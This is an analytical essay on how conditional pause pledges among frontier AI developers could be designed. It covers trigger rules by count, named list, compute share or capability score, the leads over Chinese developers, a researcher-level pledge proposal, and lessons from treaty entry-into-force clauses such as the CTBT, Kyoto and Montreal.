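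The companies reply that a lone pause lets less careful rivals take the lead. The economist Christian Catalini applied the argument to whole countries when he asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Every developer can say its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. In Gan's model, where all developers are identical, stopping alone hurt the developer that stopped but was still quite useful. If that developer were much more careful than its rivals, its pause would do less good and might do harm.

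If rivals are the only thing stopping a company from pausing, a pledge that binds everyone at once removes that obstacle. A company that blames its rivals and then refuses a well-drafted conditional pledge must have another reason, such as the benefits Amodei thinks a pause would forgo. That reason may be good, but the company should defend it openly.

The threshold is the easiest part of a pledge to check for sincerity. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July petition, Mark Zuckerberg said tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". A pledge that needed Meta's signature looked hard to trigger that week, but one that needed any four of five companies could have taken effect without Meta. A company that insists on including a known opponent should be able to explain why the pause would fail without that opponent.

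Who decides whether the condition has been met matters nearly as much. A signatory that decides for itself can always find the proof insufficient. Having an outside body apply a published standard prevents this. The pledge should also take effect automatically once the condition is met. Anthropic's wording, "we expect that we would", leaves the company to decide again later, when stopping will be expensive.

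Money that a company spends before the trigger is met is better evidence of a sincere pledge than money it promises to forfeit if it later fails to pause. A company that is certain its rivals will refuse can offer a huge penalty because it never expects to have to pause. It has much less reason to pay for inspection equipment now, or to let inspectors practise in its data centres. Even these steps might be public relations, but they would still help make the condition achievable.

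A graduated promise would be harder to fake. A developer could agree to delay its next training run by two weeks if two rivals do the same, and to pause for six months if four do. An insincere company would hesitate to sign because it might well have to carry out the two-week delay.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, describes a pledge in which individual researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for some months if at least a set number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The organisers would keep the names secret until the trigger was met and publish running totals with the labs' names removed. The proposal argues that if the pledge never took effect, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That conclusion would be hard to draw from anonymous totals alone, since fear of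 losing their jobs or visas might keep researchers from signing.

No single researcher is essential to the researchers' plan, so nobody can demand concessions in exchange for signing. But the threshold applies to each lab separately, so the staff of the least willing lab can still veto the halt for everyone. A commenter argued that a year-long halt would need people at xAI, because the companies trailing the leaders were only two to five months behind.

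### Remedies

If a pledge takes effect once any four of five developers join, no single developer can veto it, but each can still wait for the others to join. Miceli's main point is that free riders and holdouts call for different remedies. Governments deal with free riders by taxing everyone to pay for the public good, and with holdouts by compulsory purchase, where the owner receives the market price and can't refuse to sell. A pause pledge may need both kinds of remedy, depending on its threshold.

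A deadline puts a limit on waiting. In the game with two undecided developers, if the pledge expires before the pause has lost a quarter of its value, both wait until the last day. They then face the simultaneous choice, and at least one signs 56% of the time, so the pledge fails 44% of the time. On average, this is still better for them than waiting indefinitely. After a failure everybody still wants a pause, so the developers may expect an extension and ignore the date. A deadline tied to an outside event, such as the planned start of a large training run, would be more believable, because the pause would be worth less afterwards.

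Penalizing companies that don't join reduces both problems. Suppose three developers have signed, the threshold is four, and any company outside the pledge must pay a charge of more than 2 once it takes effect. Each of the two undecided developers then does better by signing, whatever the other does. At a threshold of five, a charge on the company that blocks the pledge reduces the side payment it can extract by half the charge. A charge of 6 would cut the last developer's share from 5 to 2, the amount it gets without any side payment. Governments could impose such penalties through public contracts or taxes, and staff could impose a smaller one by leaving for a company that had signed.

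The charge could also be set to deter only unreasonable refusals. *Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) proposes dividing the profits of a sale by shares fixed in advance and adding a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their choices do to others. A developer that blocks a five-company pause deprives the others of gains worth 8, so it would pay 8. It would then sign if it stood to lose 6 from the pause, and refuse only if its loss exceeded the others' combined gain. Someone would have to estimate those gains to set the tax, which is hard when even the companies disagree about the danger.

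Separate deals can win over one company at a time. A sponsor could promise four of the five developers Tabarrok's bonus, payable if the pledge fails, so that each signs regardless of what it expects the others to do. The fifth, knowing this, gains 2 by signing and needs no bonus. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* derives the best order in which to approach the parties in a large class of such problems.

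Whether a sponsor needs to offer companies different terms depends on how each company reacts to the others' signatures. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that banning different terms reduces participation when parties become more eager as others join, but has little or no effect when they become less eager. The first case fits a unanimous pledge, and the second fits the last place in a four-company pledge. The offers should also be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that offering different terms can work when everyone sees the offers, but not when each party sees only its own and assumes that the others received the terms it expected.

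But public concessions give every company a reason to sign last. The signatories could prevent this with a clause giving each of them any concession that one of them receives. The four could then no longer pay the fifth 3, because they would owe one another the same amount. Any exemption would also apply to all five. The clause is a mistake if the last company's objection is real, because it could make a pause worth 7 to the group fail over a payment of 1.

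Sovereign bonds, the debts governments sell to investors, provide a remedy for holdouts with a long record. A government that can't repay asks its bondholders to accept less, and each would rather keep its full claim while the others accept. Bonds under New York law traditionally required every holder's consent to change the payments. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the debt eventually accepted reduced terms, but several investment funds refused and sued. The funds won a court order that barred Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it paid the funds too, and in 2016 Argentina settled for billions of dollars.

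Collective action clauses let a large majority, often 75% by value, change the terms for every holder. In Argentina's next restructuring, in 2020, holders of about 94% of the eligible bonds agreed, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to about 99%. Newer versions protect the minority by requiring the issuer to offer everyone the same terms.

The developers could write a similar clause into a general agreement, letting any four of the five set a pause's date, length and exemptions for all of them. A company that voted against the pause would still have to stop, so it could neither sell its vote, as the last developer could, nor collect 4 by staying out. The difficulty would then be getting companies to join the agreement, since each would risk having to follow a pause it opposed. A company might accept that risk early on, while the agreement is abstract and it doesn't know whether it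 will be in the minority.

Bondholders accept a collective action clause when they buy the bond, but a developer that never signs a pause pledge hasn't agreed to be bound by a majority. In 2012, Greece passed a law that added these clauses to bonds it had already issued under Greek law. It couldn't do the same to its bonds under English law, and holders of many of those rejected the restructuring and were repaid in full. A legislature could likewise bind every AI company under its jurisdiction to a majority decision, but a foreign developer would have to agree.

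## Which developers the trigger should count

The drafters of a pause pledge have to decide whose signatures count toward the trigger before any developer can withhold one. Phrases such as "every other major lab" and "at or near the frontier" don't specify which developers count.

Drafters can choose among three rules that are more exact. A count requires signatures from any k of n developers, such as any four of the five large American ones. A named list requires signatures from particular companies, regardless of who else signs. A weighted share requires the signatories to hold a combined share of some quantity, such as 75% of the computing power in use. The quantity can also be the number of models above a capability level, so that the pledge binds once the makers of most or all of those models have signed.

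Under an "any four of five" trigger, it takes two companies to block the pause. If the trigger requires every company on a named list, each one has a veto, however weak it has become. If it requires companies that together hold a 75% weighted share, any company with more than 25% has a veto.

A list of named developers goes out of date as new ones appear, because adding a developer requires an amendment. A count of participating companies lasts longer if the drafters also define which companies are eligible. Otherwise, a few weak companies could trigger a pause that the leaders ignore. A weighted share can follow changes in the industry, but only if somebody keeps measuring the weights.

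If the trigger names specific developers, disputes would mostly be about whether a company that buys one of them inherits its promise. If it requires a certain number of developers, the question is whether two subsidiaries of one parent count as one or two. If it requires a weighted share of developers, someone has to measure that share, and whoever does so in effect decides whether the pause begins.

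### Five American developers, three rules

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025. Its unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
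| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The next table applies one version of each rule to these five. The named list is Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three developers whose models scored best in November 2026.

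| Developers that sign | Share of the five's computing power | Any four of five | All three named | At least 75% of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 74% | No | Yes | No |
| Those three and Meta | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except Anthropic | 81% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone except Google | 74% | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone except OpenAI | 72% | Yes | No | No |
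| All five | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both the count and the weighted share would let the pause begin without Anthropic, whose model topped a leading ranking in November. The named list would prevent that, but it would let Meta and SpaceXAI carry on.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a veto under the weighted share, though DeepMind's is very fragile. If DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of Epoch's range, it would hold only 18% of the total and lose its veto. If it were at the top, DeepMind would hold 36%, and OpenAI would fall just below 25% and lose its veto instead. Both vetoes therefore depend on a number that outsiders can't estimate to within a factor of two.

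Whether the trigger is met also depends on the total used to measure participation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half. If the drafters set the threshold at 75% of the world's AI computing power, the pledge wouldn't bind even if all five signed.

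If the trigger counted the chips each company owns instead of the chips it uses, Oracle's signature would count for far more than Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power.

Even a rule based on use leaves room for dispute. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no definition of "frontier" use. It isn't sure how much of DeepMind's computing power supports Google's ordinary business, or whether to count chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users, which a pause in training would not affect.

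Counting only the power that goes into pretraining might avoid this, but the rule would then ignore most of what developers do to improve their models. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026.

Any set of weights also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled during 2025, and the figures above would already be a year old in a pledge signed in December 2026. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and each new rental contract moves weight from one developer to another.

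### Counting by capability

A rule based on capability would count developers whose models are good enough to matter. In late 2026, the usual measure is the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining many tests into one score.

| Developer | Best score, 27 October 2026 | Best score, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 |
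| Google | 50 | 61 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | 46 | 47 |

The October scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). No other developer scored above Google's 50 that day, so Meta and SpaceXAI scored 50 or lower. By 27 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Meta was somewhere between Moonshot and Anthropic.

Suppose a pledge binds once every developer within five points of the leader has signed. On 27 October, those developers were Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic retook first place from Google in the second week of November. OpenAI's new model came second on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later Google was third, four points behind the leader, with a model that Artificial Analysis'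 *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) called the company's fourth in seven weeks.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had signed on 27 October, their two signatures would have bound them, and Google's rise to first place would have released them within about two weeks. A rival could release signatories this way on purpose. Drafters can prevent that by fixing the trigger set on the day the pledge takes effect, but a strong competitor would then remain outside the pause.

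The same rule lets a developer avoid being counted by keeping its best model private. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, though for other reasons, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. An index of public models would have ranked the company too low during that period. Embedded evaluators could report on private models if every company allowed them in.

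Which developers count also depends heavily on the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests in October, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose weights the developer publishes or plans to publish) went from 3 points to 12. A rule that counted developers within five points of the leader would have included that open-weight model's developer under the old version but not the new one. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart.

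Even the top of the ranking is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in late November, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a newer set of 206 professional tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). thezvi observed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models all tie at 62 on the Intelligence Index if Fable 5.2 runs one effort setting below its maximum.

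Overall scores can also hide differences in the skill that matters. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on Epoch's own index, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it at software engineering. Software engineering is probably the more relevant score for a pause meant to slow AI that builds better AI.

Drafters who want a capability rule should therefore specify the test, its version, the effort setting and the body that runs it. They can't keep one version forever, because models eventually get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

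### When a developer enters, merges or falls behind

A capability rule covers a new developer as soon as it releases a strong model. A fixed count or a named list omits that developer until the signatories amend the text, and any signatory that no longer supports the pause has a reason to vote for an amendment that makes the pause harder to trigger.

Mergers can change which developers hold a veto. SpaceX has already acquired xAI, which had been the only large specialist AI company to own most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If Meta now bought SpaceXAI, the combined company would hold 26% of the five's computing power, giving it a veto at a 75% threshold that neither company has today. Under an "any four of five" rule, only four developers would be left, so each would gain a veto. The drafters could avoid this by counting the merged company's signature twice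 or by lowering the number to three.

If the trigger names the companies that must join, a company that falls far behind keeps its veto, even if its own pause would hardly reduce the danger. It could then demand concessions from the others in return for a signature that adds very little. Reviewing the list every year would limit this problem. A mixed rule might work better still. For instance, it could require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by name plus either Meta or SpaceXAI, so that neither of the two weaker companies has a veto on its own.

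### How long a partial pause can last

The developers left out of the trigger set determine how long the others can pause before losing their lead. Suppose the outsiders trail by L months, meaning their best models match what the leaders had L months ago. If the leaders pause and the outsiders keep their usual pace, the lead shrinks by one month every month and is gone after L months.

If the leaders slow to a fraction s of their usual speed instead, the lead lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months. A seven-month lead allows a complete halt for seven months or a slowdown to half speed for fourteen. In both cases the leaders end up seven months behind where they would have been. Their total delay is therefore limited to the size of their lead, and they can choose only how to spread it over time. A company that insists on keeping three months of a seven-month lead can delay by four months in total.

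L depends on the nearest developer outside the pause, which is Meta or SpaceXAI if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pause. In May 2026, a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* put the lag at two to five months, based on Epoch's index, where the best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of five or six points is about four to five months.

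If all five American developers pause, their closest remaining competitors are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might grow to nine months, because the US has restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent elsewhere in Asia and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

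These figures are less exact than they look. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an older American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag, which are to compare the Chinese model with the next better American one, with the next worse one, or with a smooth line through all the American models. These methods can give very different lags. Epoch AI put open-weight models 8 points and four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

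The simple formula also assumes that outsiders progress at the same speed whatever the leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers' speed does depend on the leaders, because they draw on American work. For example, they use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Following a few months behind also lets them buy training data after its price has dropped and use techniques that others have already proved.

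The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about thirteen months. IFP calculates that distillation closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk concludes from this that China would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow American work at all.

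In a complete halt, Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models but would get no new ones. On these figures, the American lead would last between seven months, if the existing models are enough to keep Chinese developers at full speed, and fourteen, if they have to do everything themselves. ChinaTalk also estimates that Epoch's figure understates the lead by about two months, because American developers keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese developers do.

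Limits on computing power would use up the lead more slowly than a halt. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous amount of computing power. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's thirteen months is a little over three months per doubling. If the American developers halved their computing power, they would lose about three months of their lead instead of half of it. ChinaTalk expects such restrictions to use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it.

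This is a good argument against the idea that any American slowdown lets China win the race. But it depends on scarce evidence about distillation, and the benefit of distillation may already be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data that others harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If Chinese developers are already learning much less from American models, a pause would slow them less than ChinaTalk's figures imply. They would also be further behind when the pause started.

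### Chinese and open-weight developers

The marchers wanted to close the gap by including everyone. In July, *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* worded the condition as every other major AI company "(and China)", which adds a country to a list of companies. This matters because a Chinese company's signature may not be enough. Its government could order it to keep training, or enforce a pause the company never agreed to. In his September essay, Amodei left coordination with authoritarian states to governments for this sort of reason, and stressed how hard it would be to verify compliance.

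A Chinese developer also has less to gain than the leaders from a joint pause, since an equal halt would leave it several months behind. American policy gives it further reasons for suspicion. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times reported that OpenAI backs them too. Such controls may well lengthen an American-only pause by increasing the lead, but they also make it harder to ask a Chinese company to stop voluntarily.

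The alternative is to count only American companies. That set is easier to assemble, but developers in other countries could keep working during the pause. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large a lead the companies and the government think is enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. She inferred from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", which would mean that no lead is ever large enough for a pause to begin.

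Similar estimates of the American lead have led to opposite conclusions. David Sacks has put the lead at six to nine months and added that "every month counts". ChinaTalk starts from a similar lead and concludes that the US could regulate by itself.

Qian thinks the fear of China comes less from measured capability than from selective evidence about other things. She disputes the common claim that returning researchers will give China the edge, because of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She also disputes the claim that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the US, since industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and it can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Her rebuttals are persuasive for a pause of a few months, when neither factor has much time to matter, but less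 reassuring for a pause of several years.

A pledge limited to American companies could deal with this by setting a minimum lead in advance. For instance, it could allow signatories to resume once a Chinese model comes within three months of the best American one, as judged by a named body with a stated method. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the companies would have to argue about it before signing instead of during the pause.

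Computing power is a poor guide to which countries the trigger should include. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips, so the true share may be higher. A trigger weighted by computing power could easily be met without any Chinese developer signing, even though Chinese developers would be the main source of leakage.

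Open-weight models raise a separate problem, since anyone can download one and train it further. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models with open weights. A developer that joins the pause can't recall models it has already published. If the pause covers only pretraining, a company with enough chips could keep improving a published model through post-training.

In October 2026 the best models with published weights came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. Both scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot, also Chinese, scored 46 with Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet released its weights. A drafter worried about Chinese companies should look at Moonshot's score, while one worried about outsiders taking over a published model should look at the score of 32. Those outsiders could catch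 up quickly if Moonshot published its weights during the pause, so signatories with open-weight models should also promise not to release new ones until the pause ends.

### A pledge by researchers

The May 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would count employees at each company instead of counting companies. It leaves open N, the number of signers needed at each developer, and K, the number of months they would stop working on AI capabilities. Signers could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against their employer's rules, or come to work and do only safety research.

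The idea for the proposal came partly from biologists who agreed to stop work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. The organisers would first survey researchers to ask whether they would sign any version of the pledge. If enough said yes, the organisers would build a website where people could prove where they work and sign with their real names, which would stay secret until the trigger was met.

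The proposal lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Six months later, the list already looked dated. Moonshot, which isn't on it, had the strongest Chinese model in October, and Zhipu, also missing, had caught up with DeepSeek.

A single N for all seven would also be very uneven. Qian writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. If N were 5% of Anthropic's staff, the pledge would need everyone at DeepSeek. A percentage of each company's researchers would be fairer, though the organisers would have to find out how many researchers each company has.

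The author asked readers whether the pledge could work without the Chinese companies. Staff at those companies may face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. Many researchers in the US are also in a weak position, because a foreign employee on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. If the organisers leave the Chinese companies out, the leakage argument limits K to roughly the Chinese lag, which averages about seven months according to Epoch.

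The organisers would also have difficulty confirming each signer's employer without the employer finding out, and the author admits that every way of verifying a work email address carries some risk. Signers who change jobs would have to withdraw, or the totals would be wrong.

A commenter raised the more basic objection that a walkout by researchers would slow progress very little if progress depends mostly on chips and data. The commenter wanted signers to promise to work on safety during the stoppage, ideally on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans, so that the time would be useful even if capabilities kept advancing. The author replied that developers are generally thought to still need their researchers, but conceded that the period in which a walkout would have much effect may be ending. As AI does more of the research itself, a company would lose less when its staff stopped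 work, so the threat of a strike would put less pressure on it.

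## What treaty entry-into-force clauses show

Governments routinely use participation triggers, because a country that accepts a burdensome rule usually wants to know that others will accept it too. A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets how many countries, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty becomes binding. Treaty drafters have tried minimum counts, lists of named countries and weighted shares, and their record shows how each type of trigger works when the parties have legal advisers, need legislative approval and face rivals.

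### From signature to entry into force

A government usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. It then ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature, by sending a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty binds nobody until enough governments have ratified it to satisfy the entry-into-force clause, and most clauses then add a delay so that governments can prepare.

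Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no entry-into-force clause takes effect once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. Drafters who want a lower threshold therefore have to write one into the treaty.

Under another of the convention's default rules, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below the number that brought it into force. In the theory of minimum participation, a signatory stays in because its departure would release everyone else. Most treaties lack this deterrent because the trigger applies only once. A pause pledge meant to lapse when a signatory leaves has to provide for that explicitly.

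### A named list: the nuclear test ban

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996, but the treaty has never entered into force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these states were chosen because they had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) adds that they had taken part in the negotiations.

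The rule picks out the countries that could most easily have built a bomb, but it also covers countries such as Belgium and Peru, which nobody expected to test one. Britain, China and Russia wanted a clause that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel, because they didn't want to give up testing while those three could still test. This is the leakage argument, and it led to a list on which any country can keep the treaty from entering into force.

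The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed two-thirds in favour.

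The CTBT is slightly further from entering into force than it was over a decade ago. The US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) counted 36 of the 44 required ratifications in April 2012, and there are now 35. Well over 170 states have ratified the treaty, but most of them don't count toward the trigger because they aren't among the 44 states whose ratification is required.

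An early draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made entry into force depend on the countries that hosted stations in its monitoring network. India withdrew its stations in June 1996, partly to get off that list, but the negotiators switched to a list based on which countries had nuclear reactors, and India was on that one too. India argued that a treaty couldn't impose anything on a state without its consent, and that making entry into force depend on India was a way of pressuring it. It also objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarming. India blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

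India can block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force, a power it never asked for. Other countries can win over a holdout by granting a concession it wants, but India wanted to be left out of the clause altogether. Drafters of a pause pledge could make the same mistake by naming a company whose chief executive has already said no. It would be sensible to ask each company before listing it, although this would also let the most reluctant company avoid being counted.

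The treaty's Preparatory Commission, an interim body in Vienna, has spent more than twenty years building a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but those can't begin until it enters into force. Every two years the ratifiers and signatories hold a conference to press the missing states to ratify, but the conference can't waive the requirement that they do so. *Report of the Conference* (Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 2001) lists 109 states at the second one. In a recent declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty's supporters regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states on the list. In its report on 2025, the Vienna organisation still called entry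 into force a central priority (CTBTO, 2026).

Nuclear testing has almost stopped even though the treaty's trigger has not been met. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* names only India, Pakistan and North Korea as having tested since 1996. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty. The older nuclear powers had already run hundreds of tests and could maintain their weapons with computer simulation, so they gave up little by stopping. A frontier AI developer has no such substitute for its next training run.

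### Count plus weight: Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The 55-party requirement was easy to meet, and Iceland's ratification fulfilled it in May 2002. Meeting the emissions requirement took another two and a half years.

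In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The US accounted for 36.1% of the 1990 emissions counted toward entry into force, which left 63.9%, or 8.9 points above the required 55%. Australia, with 2.1%, refused the following year. The table shows the share that would have remained if one more country had refused.

| Country | Share of 1990 emissions | Left if only this country refuses | Left if the US refuses too | Left if the US and Australia refuse too |
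|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.4% | 82.6% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 91.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Germany | 7.4% | 92.6% | 56.5% | 54.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 95.7% | 59.6% | 57.5% |

At first, no single country could block the Kyoto Protocol, not even the US. After the US left, Russia could. After Australia left too, so could Japan and, in principle, Germany, though the European Union wanted the protocol in force and its members to ratify together. A weighted threshold that gives no country a veto when it is drafted can therefore give some countries one after others refuse to join.

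The other parties won the pivotal countries' support mostly by offering them favorable accounting rules. At Bonn in July 2001, they let Japan count up to 13 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests towards its target, and gave Canada 12 million. Russia got about 17 million at Bonn, asked for more, and received 33 million at the Marrakesh meeting that November. A holdout developer might ask for similar exemptions.

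Russia then waited three more years. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the EU's flexibility was bound to help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005. Nobody can prove that the trade deal caused the ratification. Russia had its own reason to join, because its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 and it would have spare allowances to sell. It also had a reason to hesitate, because the US, which would have been the largest buyer, was not taking part.

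Russia's leverage came partly from the clause's fixed baseline. By 2004 it emitted much less than in 1990, but its weight under the clause was still 17.4%. A pause pledge weighted by computing power at a fixed date would create the same distortion much sooner, because developers' computing power changes quickly.

The 2015 Paris Agreement has a similar clause, which required at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It entered into force less than eleven months after it was adopted. Counting the whole world's emissions made the agreement much harder to block. China had 20.1% of the total and the US 17.9%, so 62% would have remained if both had refused. If Russia, with 7.5%, had refused as well, the agreement would have fallen just short. China and the US joined on the same day in September 2016, which removed most of the uncertainty for everyone else.

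The design of the clause explains only part of the difference. Each country chooses its own emissions target under Paris, so joining commits a government to little that it hadn't already decided to do. Governments also hurried because they wanted the agreement in force before the American election that November. It stayed in force after the United States withdrew in 2020 and again in January 2026 because its terms don't require the remaining parties to account for 55% of emissions.

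A conditional pause resembles the Kyoto Protocol more than the Paris Agreement, because it places a real burden on the companies whose participation matters most. Quick signatures on an AI pledge would therefore deserve some suspicion, since the companies may have agreed because it requires little of them.

### Weight plus pressure on outsiders: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed governments to cutting their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least eleven countries representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked it by not ratifying. The clause also set 1 January 1989 as the earliest start date, and the protocol took effect that day, less than sixteen months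 after its adoption. An early ratifier ran no risk of being bound much before its competitors.

Under the Montreal Protocol, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members a year after the treaty entered into force. Later they stopped exporting to non-members as well, and the rules extended to products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore became more expensive as more countries joined, whereas a free rider usually gains more as others join. In the five-developer example, a trade penalty worth more than 2 would bring the fifth company into a four-company pause.

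The protocol also offered reluctant countries money to join. China and India did not join until the members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

Good drafting does not explain all of the Montreal Protocol's success. *What does Network Analysis teach us about International Environmental Cooperation?* (Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2021) cites research that attributes the success to the rapid arrival of a cheap substitute for CFCs. Chemical companies could then sell the substitute, but AI companies have no product to sell in place of more capable models, except perhaps better service on their existing models.

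### Weight by industry share: recycling ships

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009, which sets safety and environmental rules for scrapping ships, has the entry-into-force clause closest to a trigger weighted by industry share. Yards in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Turkey do most of this dangerous work. The clause requires that at least fifteen states join, that their fleets make up at least 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and that their combined maximum annual recycling volume over the previous ten years equal at least 3% of their own fleets' tonnage.

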